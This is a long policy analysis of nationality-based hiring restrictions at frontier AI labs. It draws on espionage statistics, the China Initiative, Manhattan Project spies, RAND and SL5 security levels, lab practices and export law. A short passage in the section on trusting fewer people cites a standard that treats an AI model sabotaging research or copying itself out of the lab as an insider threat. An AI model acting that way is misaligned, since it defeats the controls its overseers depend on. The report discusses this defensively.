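The other part of the argument concerns rewards. China has more than 200 talent recruitment plans, according to *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021). The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, offered salaries, research money and laboratory space. Its target was 2,000 experts, and it had recruited more than 7,000 by 2017. Tromblay (2025), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that such programmes have used engineers inside American companies to obtain trade secrets.

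Nowrasteh found only fragmentary evidence that the benefits China offers returning researchers encourage espionage. They might do so, since an applicant who brings a former employer's methods has more to offer, but most people who take a job in China steal nothing. The rewards also aren't confined to Chinese citizens. Just Security reports that Beijing has courted leading researchers who had no ties to China.

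Nationality is also easy to check, because an employer can establish it from a passport in minutes. Checking someone's contacts, finances and travel takes far longer and requires judgement, and the person can lie. Faking a nationality is harder but possible. Some of the ten Russian agents the FBI arrested in 2010 had posed as Canadians or Americans for years. Because the rule is simple, a rival also knows which nationalities it excludes and can send someone else.

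### What the counts of spies show

Nowrasteh, who directs immigration research at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the most useful count by birthplace. His database contains 1,485 people whom the US authorities identified as spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019. It covers spying on both the government and companies. Most of the people had been convicted, but some were awaiting trial, had fled or had died.

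Nowrasteh estimated a yearly rate for each group by comparing its number of identified spies with its resident population. For foreign-born groups, he added temporary visitors to the population.

| Place of birth | Identified spies | Chance per person per year | Chance without arms-export cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 1 in 25.8 million |
| All other countries | 890 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 5.3 million |
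| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Taiwan | 41 | 1 in 517,000 | 1 in 785,000 |
| Russia | 35 | 1 in 499,000 | 1 in 919,000 |
| Iran | 84 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 168,000 |

The last column matters because 815 of the 1,485 people had broken the arms-export law, and many of them weren't spies in the usual sense. For example, 281 had supplied people in Mexico, probably mostly drug cartels.

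The figures give some support for using birthplace as a guide. People born in China were about 32 times as likely as native-born Americans to be identified as spies, or 42 times excluding the arms-export cases. But the rate for people born in Taiwan, which Belfield would invite into an allied consortium, was not far below the rate for people born in China.

The chances of spying are tiny for every group. At the rate in the table, a lab with 300 Chinese-born employees would have one identified spy about every 1,300 years. That figure greatly understates the risk to a lab, since most of the people in Nowrasteh's population figures never had access to a valuable secret and many were tourists. The ratio between groups is also unreliable for a lab. Chinese immigrants are more likely than native-born Americans to work in science and engineering, where there is more to steal, so comparing them with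 the whole population exaggerates the difference. Counting tourists shrinks the difference by making the Chinese rate look lower.

It also matters which country benefits from the spying. Nowrasteh's tables list 276 people who spied for China, of whom 171 (62 percent) were born there and 65 were born in the United States. Excluding those who spied on the government or only broke the arms-export law leaves 109 who spied on companies or other private organisations. Of those, 79 (72 percent) were born in China. A restriction on people born in China would therefore cover most of the spies who should worry a frontier lab, but miss more than a quarter of them.

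Ancestry is a much worse guide. Only five of the 583 native-born American spies were ethnically Chinese, a slightly smaller share than in the native-born population as a whole.

A rule based on citizenship would miss even more people, because many Chinese-born engineers have become Americans. Kim (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, studied the 276 people charged between 1996 and 2020 under the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Court records rarely give a defendant's race, so Kim used names as a proxy. Of the 104 defendants with Chinese names, 44 percent were Chinese nationals and about half were apparently US citizens.

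Prosecutors alleged that 46 percent of the defendants, about 127 people, had stolen for someone in China. Even if all 46 or so Chinese nationals were among them, a ban on Chinese citizens would have covered only 36 percent of that group. The true share may be higher, since Kim assumed that defendants were Americans unless an indictment or press release identified them as foreign. Another 42 percent of the defendants had allegedly stolen for an American person or company.

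### How selective prosecution distorts the counts

The number of known spies depends on how many people spied and what share of them investigators caught. Two groups of 100,000 people might each include ten spies. If investigators watch the first group closely and catch six, but catch only two in the second, the first group will appear to have three times as many spies.

The observed ratio between two groups' rates of theft is the real ratio multiplied by the ratio of their chances of getting caught, and nobody knows either of those two numbers. If Chinese-born thieves were, for example, four times as likely as American-born ones to get caught, a real ratio of eight to one would appear in Nowrasteh's table as 32 to one.

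Investigators may have looked harder for Chinese spies. Kim's earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), examined 187 defendants in trade-secret cases from 1997 to 2015. People with Chinese names made up 17 percent of defendants up to 2009 and 52 percent afterwards. Kim couldn't rule out a real increase in theft by people of Chinese descent, or a legitimate decision to concentrate on thefts that help China. But investigators who spend more time on one group have less time for others, and tend to find more crime where they look.

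Nowrasteh warns of a similar bias in favour of friendly countries. According to the US government, Israel probably did a lot of spying in the United States in the mid-1990s, but prosecutors rarely brought charges. The government can deal with an ally's spies through diplomacy, so they may never appear in a count.

The count also depends on how skilled the spies are. Nowrasteh thinks that many people who spy for China are experts in their own fields but amateurs at spying, so they are easier to catch than trained officers. If so, the count exaggerates China's share of all spies, though it may also miss China's own trained officers.

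One way to look for bias is to compare how cases end. If prosecutors demanded equally strong evidence against everyone, cases against different groups should fail about equally often, other things being equal. In his 2021 study with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, Kim counted defendants as possibly innocent if a jury acquitted them, prosecutors dropped every charge, or they were guilty only of something like lying to investigators. This applied to 25 percent of defendants with Chinese names and 11 percent of those with Western names.

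The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a Washington think tank, says such cases may also fail because it is hard to prove that a defendant meant to benefit Beijing. In August 2026, a judge overturned the jury's espionage verdicts against Ding for lack of such proof, leaving only the theft convictions. But this difficulty probably explains little of the gap that Kim found, because only 11 of the 276 defendants were charged with economic espionage without also being charged with ordinary trade-secret theft, which doesn't require that proof.

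Counting only convictions would remove some innocent people from the data, but it wouldn't correct for investigators looking harder at one group. Judges face a similar problem in individual cases. Prosecutors brought 21 charges against Haoyang Yu, a Chinese-born American who had worked for the chip company Analog Devices, but he was convicted only of possessing one stolen design. The judge accepted that there had been implicit bias but refused to dismiss the case, according to the Lexington Observer. Yu had committed a crime, but investigators might never have found it if he had come from somewhere else.

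Publicity adds to the impression that the thieves are Chinese. Kim found that the Justice Department issued press releases for 83 percent of defendants with Chinese names and 51 percent of those with Western names. Nowrasteh relied partly on press releases to find spies, although for trade-secret cases he also had a database of all known prosecutions.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018, during Trump's first term. The department said it would prosecute trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage, and protect critical infrastructure.

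Nowrasteh identified 30 people prosecuted under the initiative by the end of 2019 who were in the United States when they allegedly spied. Twenty-one were born in China. Twelve of the 30 cases were mainly about trade secrets or economic espionage, while the others involved offences such as smuggling, visa fraud and acting as an unregistered foreign agent. The department also took credit for some cases it had started years before the initiative existed.

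Four of the 30 were born in the United States, and none of the four was ethnically Chinese. The four included former officers of the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency and an employee of the State Department. Staff with access to secrets at these agencies normally have to be American citizens. China could not easily place its own citizens there, and it recruited Americans.

Many later cases were against academics. Law360's *'Overheated'* counted nearly two dozen whom prosecutors had indicted, the great majority for mistakes in government paperwork or allegedly lying to investigators. More of the cases had ended in dismissal than conviction. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reported that prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology scientist, in January 2022, after what he called 371 days of "living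 hell".

Michael German, a former FBI agent, partly blamed political pressure for the failures. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling*, 2021) that investigators and prosecutors had to produce indictments connected to China to match what politicians were saying about the threat.

Olsen ended the initiative on 23 February 2022, after a review. He said that real security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping the cases under one label had helped create the impression that the department applied a lower standard to conduct connected with China. He said the department would continue to prosecute Chinese espionage, but would look more carefully at evidence of intent and at the connection to national security in research-grant cases.

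The failed cases against academics are weak evidence about theft from companies, because most of them were not about theft. They are better evidence of what happens when officials start with a nationality and then look for an offence. Only 3 percent of the trade-secret cases in Kim's study involved a university or government research institution. This is unsurprising, because academics publish most of what they discover and so have far fewer secrets to lose than a frontier lab.

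### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is a useful test because historians now know of several people who spied on it for the Soviet Union. The project didn't knowingly give Soviet citizens access to its secrets, so it had something like the rule that some people now want for frontier labs.

Klaus Fuchs did perhaps the most damage. He was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and joined the British bomb project in 1941. He was already passing secrets to the Soviets when he became a British subject in 1942. In late 1943 he came to the United States with a team of British scientists, and American officials relied on Britain's assurance that it had cleared him. From Los Alamos he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

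Theodore Hall was born in New York and was 18 when he started work at Los Alamos. He approached the Soviets himself in October 1944 and later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, was also from New York. George Koval, who worked at the Oak Ridge plant, was born in Iowa but had lived in the Soviet Union during the 1930s and trained with its military intelligence service.

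Given what the project knew about these four, a ban on Soviet citizens would have stopped none of them. A ban on all foreigners would have stopped only one of them, Fuchs. It would also have kept out the rest of the British team and, for a time, Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he led the construction of the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

Checks on individuals might have done better, but they also failed. A thorough look at Koval's past should have revealed his years in the Soviet Union. British security officials had a report that Fuchs was a communist and cleared him anyway.

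In August 1946, fears about atomic secrets led Congress and President Truman to enact the Atomic Energy Act, which ended the sharing of nuclear information with other countries, including Britain. Allied investigators had exposed a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, as a Soviet spy earlier that year, but didn't yet know about Fuchs, who had left Los Alamos in June. The act came too late to protect the wartime designs. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, while Britain had to develop its own and tested it in 1952. Close nuclear cooperation between Britain and the United States resumed only in 1958.

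Keeping out Soviet citizens may still have stopped some spies. Historians can study only the spies who got in, not those the ban may have kept out. The Soviet Union also benefited from communism's appeal to many people in the West. China's ideology attracts far fewer foreigners, and China may depend more on money and family ties, which would make nationality a better guide now than in the 1940s.

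### A worked example

In an invented example, a lab has 3,000 staff, of whom 300 are citizens of a rival state. Five in every 1,000 of the rival's citizens would steal, compared with one in every 1,000 of the other staff. The lab should expect 1.5 thieves among the 300 and 2.7 among the other 2,700, or 4.2 in total.

Excluding the 300 removes 1.5 of the 4.2 thieves, or 36 percent, and turns away 298.5 innocent people, or 199 for each thief. The rival's citizens are five times as likely to steal as everyone else, but most of the thieves are in the other group because it is nine times as large.

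Suppose instead that the lab vets all its staff, and the checks catch half of the thieves and wrongly flag 2 percent of the innocent. The table also shows two ways to combine vetting with nationality.

| Policy | Thieves removed, out of 4.2 | Innocent people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the rival's citizens | 1.5 | About 299 turned away |
| Vet all staff | 2.1 | About 60 flagged |
| Vet only the rival's citizens | 0.75 | About 6 flagged |
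| Exclude the rival's citizens and vet everyone else | 2.85 | About 299 turned away and 54 flagged |

Vetting everyone removes more thieves than exclusion does and affects far fewer innocent people. Being flagged may also harm them less than being excluded, since the lab can investigate further or move them to less sensitive work. This comparison assumes that vetting catches half of the thieves. If it catches less than 36 percent, exclusion removes more. Doing both gives the best protection, but adding exclusion to vetting turns away almost 300 innocent people to remove an average of 0.75 more thieves.

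Nationality could still help a lab decide whom to check first if thorough checks are too expensive to give to everyone. The third row shows that vetting only the rival's citizens finds one thief for every 400 checks, compared with one for every 2,000 among the other staff. But the lab would miss most of its thieves if it checked no one else.

The case for exclusion is much stronger if the difference between the groups is larger. Suppose the rival's citizens were 30 times as likely to steal, which is close to the difference in Nowrasteh's table. The lab would then expect nine thieves among the 300, and excluding all 300 would remove 77 percent of all the thieves. Few vetting systems could be relied on to match that. But 291 of the 300 people turned away would be innocent.

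A government might count thieves differently from the lab, since it cares most about thefts that reach the rival. Under the original numbers, if all 1.5 thieves among the rival's citizens would steal for the rival but only 0.5 of the 2.7 others would, excluding the rival's citizens would prevent three-quarters of the thefts for the rival but only a little more than a third of all thefts.

These figures hold only if the rival does not respond. If it found replacements among the remaining staff for half of the thieves it lost, exclusion would remove only 0.75 of the 4.2 thieves, or 18 percent. Vetting would lose less of its effect, because the replacements would have to pass the same checks. If the rival replaced half of its citizens caught by vetting, and the checks caught half of the replacements, vetting would still remove about 1.9 thieves. Vetting would need to catch only about 21 percent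 of thieves to match exclusion.

Excluding people by nationality would probably prevent some thefts, because a rival state is unlikely to replace every thief who is kept out. Finding another willing insider takes time, and the attempt may expose the recruiter. Some thieves also act for themselves, such as an engineer who plans to start a company, and no intelligence service will replace them.

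## What do security standards ask of the people who work at frontier labs?

A lab can try to prevent theft by excluding people, vetting them, or limiting how much any one employee can take. Security standards for frontier labs combine vetting with such limits, and both get stricter as the expected attacker gets more capable.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines the usual scale, which has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, including government officials and security staff from frontier labs, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They then worked out what a lab would need to stop attackers of increasing strength. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

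| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources | New measures for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Regular training for everyone; drills to find employees who ignore the rules |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access | An insider-threat programme; fewer people with access to weights; joint approval of sensitive actions |
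| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | A stronger insider-threat programme; occasional tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Supervision of everyone who gets near the weights; personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

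The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, but even the most capable states run only a handful of SL5-level operations.

On this scale, an employee who decides to steal counts as an SL3 attacker. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level. Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files while setting up his own company, is an SL3 case because no court has found that a government was behind him. An insider-threat programme looks for signs that an employee may be stealing, including this kind of copying.

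A spy recruited or planted by a government is harder to stop. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired, and a state can also supply its agents with money, training and a false background. Supporters of nationality rules fear this kind of insider most, and a lab must aim for SL4 or SL5 to defend against one. A lab that barred Chinese citizens but had no insider-threat programme would still have little protection against the rest of its staff.

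RAND's summary of the staff measures doesn't mention nationality. It comes closest to doing so at SL5, where the weights should be protected to the standard the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence.

RAND judged in a 2024 report that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies. Later assessments are similar. Nevo, the report's lead author, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a state's top-priority operation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier labs falls short of SL5, and that labs will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

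The lower levels look more achievable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest in their 2026 report on algorithmic secrets that most frontier developers may already have the basic measures. None of these assessments rates individual labs, so they don't show whether a particular company would stop a criminal gang.

### Five grades of job

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes into more detail about staff. It is a first draft, published in March 2026 by a task force at the Institute for Security and Technology. The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029. It thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but that doesn't commit them or their companies to the standard's contents.

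The standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close it is to the protected models and the systems around them. Most office staff would be at SenL-1. The few people at SenL-5, whom the standard calls custodians, look after the weights.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Added obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and basic checks | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
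| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Closer | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with referees | Closer still | Joint approval of sensitive actions; notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews | Intensive monitoring of work on sealed-off systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the US government's long questionnaire for security clearance applicants. However, the lab can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use.

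Labs would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Ding did most of his copying in less than a year, so if he had been screened just before he started, the next check would have come after he had finished. Monitoring would have been more likely to catch him.

Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. People at SenL-4 have passed the same kind of interviews, but they still need a custodian to accompany them and a record of everything they do there.

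The standard's rules for staff don't bar any nationality, but nationality could still affect who passes. Lin, the imagined Chinese citizen on a work visa, would presumably have more foreign contacts to report at SenL-3 than a colleague from Ohio. Lin's school, police and employment records would also be in China, where an American lab can't easily check them. If the lab failed everyone whose past it couldn't verify, it would in effect bar people who grew up in China or any other country with closed records.

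Thiergart and colleagues list the screening of non-US citizens and of staff at offices abroad among their open questions. They leave the criteria for passing or failing someone to a separate document. For outside developers of critical components, their standard reproduces general guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, which includes citizenship and nationality among the criteria an organisation may use. Thiergart and colleagues add no citizenship or nationality criterion of their own.

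Even the best private vetting may not be good enough. A lab can interview people, call their former employers and search court records, but it can't see what an intelligence agency knows about them. A state with 1,000 specialists and a $1 billion budget could build a false past that survives an ordinary background check. The task force calls its scheme the closest that the private sector can feasibly get to government clearances, and thinks labs may need government help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws.

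Whether security standards require vetting affects the case for nationality rules. In the hypothetical lab with 3,000 employees, vetting everyone removed more thieves than excluding the rival's citizens if it caught more than 36 percent of the thieves. Nobody has published a detection rate for private vetting of AI staff. Government vetting can fail, as it did when British officials cleared the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs despite a report that he was a communist.

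### Trusting fewer people

Because vetting is uncertain, the standards are also meant to reduce the number of people whose honesty matters. The invented lab had about 4.2 potential thieves among its 3,000 staff. If all 3,000 could reach the weights, any of those thieves could steal them. If only 30 could, and those 30 were as honest as the rest, the expected number of potential thieves among them would be 0.042, which means about a one in 24 chance that the group included any.

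Requiring two people to approve every sensitive action reduces the risk further, because a thief then needs an accomplice among the same 30 people. With these numbers, the chance that the group contains two thieves is about one in 1,200. The SL5 Standard suggests splitting a cryptographic key between two employees so that neither can unlock the weights alone. At least one of the two must be a custodian.

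Real thieves don't appear at random, however. A state that knew who the 30 were would target them with bribes and threats, and might try to recruit two. This is a good reason to vet and protect those people heavily, which a lab can afford to do for 30 people but not for 3,000.

The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how few people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND proposes letting most researchers work with a model through software that runs their experiments but can't give them a copy. These researchers could stay productive without the lab having to trust them with the weights.

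The SL5 Standard goes further and would keep the weights in isolated clusters, inside a network with no outside connection. Only code that the lab has tested and signed could run there, so a researcher couldn't log in and type commands. Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave. The standard leaves the exact limit open, but at one megabit per second, for example, a two-terabyte model would take about six months to copy.

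Limiting how fast data can leave would protect the weights even if an insider and a team of hackers had defeated every other defense. Some of RAND's experts considered these limits very useful and easy to live with, while others expected them to fail and to disrupt legitimate work. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data on physical disks.

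Logging helps a lab catch people who misuse the access they still have. Most companies record who opens which files. Just Security argues that AI labs should also record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, because a model can produce sensitive information that isn't in any file. Logs only help if somebody looks at them. Google apparently had the evidence of Ding's copying all along but searched it only after learning about his start-up.

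Even with all these measures, the lab has to trust a few people, such as those who sign the code, maintain the machines and read the logs. The systems also have to stop AI models from misbehaving. Thiergart and colleagues describe a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab as another kind of insider threat, and expect mostly the same defences to work against it.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

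The link that would take six months to carry the weights could carry a page of text in about a fortieth of a second. An employee who knows a valuable method wouldn't need the link, because they could explain the method in conversation.

For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote a separate scale for algorithmic secrets, based on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. It uses the same five grades of attacker. The experts considered spying through people the most serious threat, and much of their concern was about accidental leaks, such as a remark to a friend, a slide at a conference or a screen that a stranger on a train could read. They thought even amateurs could get secrets from former employees.

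Researchers remember sensitive information, so the measures restrict what they learn and how they live. At the third level, a lab would divide such information into formal compartments, each with a code name and its own confidentiality agreement. It would also screen everyone it hired and use software to look for unusual behaviour.

The fourth level starts to affect life outside the office. Employees would have to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and work remotely only from approved places. They would have to take holidays, partly because the person covering for them may notice something odd about how they do their job. The lab might also plant false information. If it gave each group a slightly different version of a document, a leaked copy would reveal which group it came from.

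At the fifth level, people who know the most sensitive methods would need a government clearance or an equivalent check. They couldn't work from home or travel freely, and might have to live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. These conditions are closer to those at wartime Los Alamos than to those at a software company, and many researchers would probably refuse them.

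The experts mostly agreed about the benefits and drawbacks of such measures, but disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. A lab can choose different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at the fourth level and its methods at only the second. That might be sensible if its methods go out of date within months.

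Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that planted employees are difficult to detect, so security depends heavily on keeping compartments separate. They also warn that a lab's own AI tools may bypass that separation. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might reveal one team's work to another without either team intending it.

### Can strong security replace nationality rules?

A lab can mostly protect its weights without considering anyone's nationality. In the invented lab, restricting access to 30 people cut the expected number of thieves who could reach the weights by 99 percent, from 4.2 to 0.042. If three of the 30 were citizens of the rival state, replacing them with other employees would reduce that number only a little further, to 0.030.

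Nationality rules could still help protect methods. Suppose 600 of the lab's researchers, 60 of them citizens of the rival state, know methods worth stealing. The lab should expect an average of 0.84 thieves among the 600. Replacing the 60 with other people would lower that to 0.60, so the lab would lose 60 researchers to avoid an average of 0.24 thieves. Compartments would limit what each thief could take, though they would not reduce the number of thieves.

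Security requirements can also introduce nationality rules, because the US government normally gives security clearances only to American citizens. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Glossary* describes a narrow exception, Limited Access Authorization, as permission for a non-citizen with rare skills that a government project urgently needs. It doesn't cover top-secret information, so it wouldn't help non-citizens much at a lab whose security was modelled on the government's highest standard.

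If a lab required clearances for its most sensitive jobs, Lin and Zhao would both lose access to those jobs. Zhao's green card exempts its holder from the deemed-export rule and the weapons-laboratory ban, but it wouldn't help here. Chen, the naturalised American, could apply for a clearance. However, the government's clearance guidelines count foreign influence and foreign preference as possible problems, so officials would probably ask about Chen's parents in Shanghai.

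A clearance requirement therefore excludes more people than a rule against citizens of rival states. It would exclude Canadians as well as Russians. It would also have kept Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's office, out of any job that required a clearance, even though both had green cards.

The effect of a clearance requirement depends on how many jobs it covers. A lab could probably fill 30 custodian posts with cleared Americans. It would struggle to do the same for several hundred research jobs that involve knowing its best methods, because many of the field's leading researchers come from abroad.

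Labs can still avoid a citizenship test at the top security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would accept an equivalent verification process in place of a government clearance, and the SL5 Standard is meant to provide one. But if private vetting proves too weak for SL5, the easiest replacement is the existing clearance system, which requires citizenship. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, argues that a secure AI programme needs cleared staff. It cites a provision for the intelligence agencies that lists clearance decisions alongside network controls and the protection of weights.

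### What the labs do

OpenAI divides its sensitive work into closed projects, a practice it calls "information tenting". It was already doing this in 2024, when it developed its o1 model. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that only employees formally admitted to a project may see or discuss its material. This has slowed collaboration and frustrated some teams. Tenting resembles the formal compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce at their third level.

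By mid-2025 OpenAI had also installed fingerprint scanners and cut its computers off from unapproved outside connections, Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, drawing on the *Financial Times*. OpenAI told the newspaper that the changes were not a response to any particular incident. According to City AM, the company stepped up these measures after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which fingerprint scanners do not prevent.

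None of these measures depends on nationality. City AM links them to wider concern about xenophobia in technology companies, where many engineers are of Asian descent. A manager who decides who joins a closed project could discriminate without any written rule, and the people left out might never know.

Former employees have described OpenAI's security as weak. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who said staff had repeatedly raised concerns with the company's leaders and board. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. The warnings began before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, so some of the problems may predate the closed projects.

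Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, blamed competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. According to one of the newspaper's sources, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

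OpenAI said that a specialist team found the recorder in the alleged bugging while searching the conference room for surveillance equipment, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). RAND's SL3 measures include regular searches for unauthorised devices, and this search worked without anyone needing to suspect Alfozan beforehand.

According to a court filing cited by The Indian Express, Alfozan used an internal AI tool at OpenAI to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. If that is true, the tool gave an engineer information he probably didn't need for his job, much as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned.

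OpenAI was training its staff to recognise spies before the arrest. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes one scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an OpenAI employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. The company also warned of people who offer money, listen in cafés or try to seduce employees. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings. Such training is suited to protecting secrets that people can leak by talking, and it applies to employees of any nationality.

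In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who check its safety work and have access similar to an employee's. He wants the law to require them across the industry. They may make AI safer, but each is another person with inside knowledge, so a lab would need to vet them as carefully as its own staff.

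The labs' published safety policies have promised less than SL5, and Nevo criticised the versions in force in early 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which doesn't cover insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo found that OpenAI's framework made no concrete security commitments for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism more likely.

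In May 2025, Anthropic applied a higher security standard to its Claude Opus 4 model, with joint approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave. But the standard did not have to withstand insiders compromised by a state. A company with that exclusion can't argue that its security makes nationality irrelevant, because it hasn't promised to stop the spies whom nationality rules target.

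Nevo thinks market pressure explains much of this. If a rival state steals a company's model, the company suffers only part of the harm, but it pays the full cost of strong security, which gives its competitors an advantage. By the same reasoning, a lab might prefer a nationality rule to better security, since refusing to hire some people costs less in the short run than rebuilding a data centre.

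### What the US government offers and asks

Nevo proposed that federal agencies develop a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access, citing the special rules for nuclear power plant workers as a precedent. The White House has since taken a step in that direction. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), it told the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days, by early October. The help offered includes threat intelligence, joint security exercises, protection for data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

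Just Security suggests that agencies could check their own intelligence on an employee and send the lab only a recommendation about access. This could address the biggest weakness in private vetting. Keeping the sensitive information with the government would also ease a conflict with California's law on background reports.

The memorandum doesn't mention nationality, and it leaves the details of vetting open. The agencies could check everyone who can reach the weights, or only the foreign nationals among them. An employee might find it hard to challenge a recommendation that came without reasons, especially if the lab was afraid to overrule it. The partnerships are voluntary, so a lab that dislikes the terms can refuse.

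On 29 April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and asked directly about nationality. They asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of them have privileged access to weights or closely related assets, and which jobs, if any, the company considers too sensitive for Chinese nationals (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The senators wanted written answers by 26 May.

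Answers to the letter's other questions would be much more useful for judging security than the total number of Chinese employees, many of whom may never have access to secrets. The senators asked how many people of any nationality can access the weights, how the companies vet and monitor those people, and whether the companies believe they can keep the weights from Chinese attackers. A lab where 20 people have access, two of them Chinese citizens, is probably safer than one where 2,000 Americans do.

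The letter doesn't propose a ban, but it relies on the Ding case, stating that the Justice Department found Ding was motivated by Chinese policies to build up the country's AI industry. Four months later, the judge overturned the espionage verdicts.

The senators also warn that people with family or money in China are especially vulnerable to pressure from Beijing. That is a reason to ask about relatives and finances, but the senators asked the companies to count Chinese nationals, and that count would leave out naturalised Americans such as Chen.

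## What does the law require and forbid when a lab selects by nationality?

Senators Banks and Grassley asked AI companies which jobs they consider too sensitive for Chinese nationals. A lab that listed such jobs might be admitting to illegal discrimination, because some Chinese nationals have green cards, and US law generally forbids employers from rejecting green-card holders for not being citizens. But ignoring nationality altogether could break export law, which may require a government licence before certain employees see certain technology.

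Labs can usually obey both export and employment law, because export law governs who receives technology, while employment law mostly governs hiring and firing. A lab can hire someone without giving them access to the few technologies that need an export licence.

### When a conversation counts as an export

The deemed-export rule applies when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a design drawing or manufacturing know-how. The rule also covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version a machine runs.

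Most information needs no licence. The Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive products and technologies, and its Bureau of Industry and Security says the ones that tend to need a licence have both civil and military uses. The rules don't cover published information or fundamental research, which is work whose results are normally published and on which the researchers have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The research exemption matters a great deal to universities but does little for a frontier lab that keeps its best methods secret.

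Technology can be released to a foreign person who inspects equipment that reveals it, or who hears or reads an explanation of it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). A sketch on a whiteboard can therefore be an export, even if no one sends a file. BIS justifies the rule by arguing that no way of passing on design know-how is more effective than working side by side.

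For people with ties to several countries, the most recent citizenship or permanent residency normally decides which country counts. In BIS's example, an Indian citizen becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom and then comes to work in the United States. A release to that person counts as an export to the UK as long as they keep their UK residency. If someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties. The usual test is easy to apply but is a weak indicator of loyalty, since someone who became Canadian last year counts as Canadian even if their home and savings are still in Beijing.

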